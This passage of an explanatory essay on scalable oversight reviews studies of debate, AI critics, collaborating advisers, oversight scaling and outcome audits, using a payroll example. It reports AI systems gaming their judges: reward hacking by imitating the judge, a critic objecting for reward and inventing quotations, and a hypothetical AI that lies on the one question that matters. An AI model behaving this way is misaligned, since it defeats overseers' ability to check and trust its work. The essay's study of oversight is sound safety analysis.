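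The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the AI's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of smaller questions to look up, written by the AI. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, again slightly below the AI's 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the listed questions were likely to help. Research also made people more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong, perhaps because they found support for some of its claims and took that as support for its conclusion.

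Another ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's score, but the result is another reason to have supervisors research a question before they see the AI's conclusion.

Earlier results were more hopeful. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to an AI answered difficult questions better than either did alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and finds that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one exchange. This suggests that they did well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest, rather than by cross-examining it. But people may have talked longer about harder questions,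 which would produce the same pattern.

If the reanalysis is right, the advantage came from people knowing things the AI didn't, and it will shrink as AI systems learn more. The payroll manager would still have the advantage of knowing about the warehouse's Sunday agreement.

Whether a method beats simply deferring to the AI is a fair test of its average accuracy, but a less suitable test when the AI might deliberately mislead people. Such an AI could answer 99 ordinary questions correctly and lie on the one that matters. A method that exposed the lie would be worth having even if it were a few points less accurate on the ordinary questions. To find out whether a method can do this, researchers have to report separately how it performs when the AI is wrong.

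### Training an AI with debates

The payroll manager could benefit from debate without judging one, if the agent's developer used debates to train the agent. Developers often train an AI by having a second AI judge its answers and rewarding the answers the judge rates highly. If the judge is weaker, the AI may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, a problem called reward hacking.

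*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to monitor the training.

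Without a critic, the AI's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or an opponent, and 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The critic's reward was the share of votes that the solution failed to win. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for an AI trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This stability is probably more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

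The critic wasn't especially honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because objecting brought more reward. With no length limit, it won almost every time with long critiques, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. This kept the contest balanced but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the other side reply kept that judge more reliable, though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

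Two other results are discouraging for efforts to make work easier to check. When the AI had to write its solution as short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. A critic trained with the correct answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. A truthful expert may therefore be unable to persuade a weaker judge, even with evidence.

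The study compares four training runs with debate and three without. It treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference in peak accuracy look more certain than it is. Mathematics also has definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues regard it as an open question whether debate would work as well where nobody can look up the truth.

### One critic, or two advisers who try to agree

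A judge may not need a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve programming and logic problems and a critic say whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was right. The critic had no reward at stake, unlike the critic in the training study, which was rewarded more for objecting.

The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

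Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell which matters more. The second condition would be harder for the payroll manager to meet. An AI critic could easily understand code better than she does, but she can check its objection only if it leads to something like the missing payment on 3 March.

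In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two AI advisers cooperate instead of debating. When the advisers disagree, they look for the specific premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each may then keep its answer or switch to the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker AI judge reads the exchange and decides. On expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate.

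A crux can be much easier to check than a whole argument. If two payroll agents disagree about a driver's pay, and the crux is whether the Sunday agreement covers agency staff, the manager can settle the dispute by reading the agreement.

But the judge may contribute little to the improvement. If the judge accepts whatever the advisers agree on, its accuracy is approximately

*P*(agree on the right answer) + *q* × *P*(still disagree),

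where *q* is its chance of choosing correctly between two answers. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer in 55% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 25%, and still disagree in 20%. A judge who guesses scores 65%, and a perfect judge of the remaining disagreements scores only 75%. The advisers have done most of the work, and the judge approves their shared mistakes along with everything else. Oversight can therefore become more accurate and more nominal at the same time.

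Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers follow their instructions honestly and that at least one of them starts with the right answer. These assumptions are reasonable for testing how advisers settle a dispute, but a supervisor can't rely on either when she doesn't know whether the AI is trustworthy.

### When the gap in ability widens

All of these methods use a strong AI to help a weaker judge, so it is important to know how well they work as the gap in ability grows. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured this in four games: a debate, a simulated war game, a search for hidden back doors in code, and Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify the liars. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate gave the overseer the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in all four games fell as the overseen system got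 stronger.

*Confirmation bias* describes a more favourable result from the debate game. More capable judges did better, and judges did no worse when the debaters were more capable. But the questions were equally hard throughout. A capable judge may have known the answers already, and a stronger debater had no harder material in which to hide a mistake. In practice, people use stronger systems for harder work, so the judge is less likely to know the answer and the system can hide mistakes more easily.

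This weakens the case for relying on a fixed supervisor with a clever procedure. A payroll manager who can barely follow a debate over this year's code may not be able to follow one over next year's. One response is a chain of AI overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger system, with a person supervising the weakest. Each supervisor is then closer in ability to the system it checks, but the chain fails if any link does. If each of five overseers independently catches a serious problem 90% of the time, the chain works only 59% of the time.

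### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a supervisor can check proofs by a method that stays just as reliable when their author is cleverer. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small part of the program applies those rules, and the result doesn't depend on how the author found the proof, whether the author is honest, or whether anybody can follow the argument. Because a computer does the checking, the proof can have millions of steps.

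In 2012, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant to check the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result in group theory whose original proof, published in 1963, fills 255 pages. The proof assistant would have checked the proof in the same way if an AI had written it.

People can know that the formal theorem is true without reading those 255 pages, but someone still has to read its statement and definitions and judge whether they match what mathematicians meant. If the definition of "solvable" accidentally included too many groups, the computer would accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem. Zhang and colleagues note that this risk arises when an AI translates an informal argument into formal steps.

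A reader can test a definition on familiar examples. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle form a solvable group and the 60 rotations of an icosahedron don't, so a definition of "solvable" that misclassifies either group is faulty, though one that passes both tests could still fail on other groups. Judging the definition takes real mathematical knowledge, but far less than judging the whole proof.

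The payroll company could use the same method. An AI might prove that the new code pays time and a half for every recorded hour over 40 in a week. The proof could be valid and the code could still skip shifts with an empty field, because the formal statement might count an hour as "recorded" only when every field is filled in. The manager understands what the company owes its workers, so she is the right person to object to that definition. But she can't read the formal statement, and a plain-language translation helps her only if it mentions the exception.

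A formal proof also needs a precise statement to prove. Nobody can define what makes a diagnosis fit a patient, or a letter to a grieving family kind, precisely enough for a proof assistant. A hospital could prove that its software never recommends more than a drug's maximum dose, but not that it recommends the right drug.

### Waiting to see what happens

A supervisor can often check work by its results, even when nobody can prove the work correct. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can compare a year of an AI's forecasts with the weather. If it rained on about 70% of the days when the AI gave a 70% chance of rain, and the AI also separated wet days from dry ones better than the old forecasts did, she has good evidence that it works. That evidence doesn't depend on her understanding the AI's method or believing what it tells her.

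Weather forecasts suit this kind of audit because the result arrives the next day and a wrong forecast usually does little damage. In medicine, patients may be harmed before the audit can detect a problem. Suppose an AI chooses blood thinners for a hospital's patients, and 3% have a serious bleed within a year, compared with 2% when doctors choose. The hospital would need to follow about 3,800 patients in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. By then, the AI's choices would have caused about 38 extra serious bleeds.

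A larger difference would show up sooner. If the AI's choices caused bleeding in 10% of patients, about 140 patients in each group would be enough to detect it. Outcome audits therefore find gross failures with fairly few patients, but find small ones only after many people have been exposed to them. They also miss failures that nobody connects to the decision, such as a cancer that appears six years after an AI dismissed a shadow on a scan. Planting errors for the reviewer to catch produces results sooner, but tests only the reviewer.

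Sometimes a company can see the results before they do any harm. The payroll manager can run the old and new code side by side for a month, pay everyone according to the old code, and list every worker whose pay would have changed. If 37 of 1,000 workers are on the list, she can look up their shifts and the rules that apply to them, and will probably find the empty fields within an hour. She doesn't need to know programming to do this, but the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both versions make. A hospital can compare the AI's choice of blood thinner with the doctor's in the same way, but each patient can take only one of the two drugs, so nobody will see what the other would have done.
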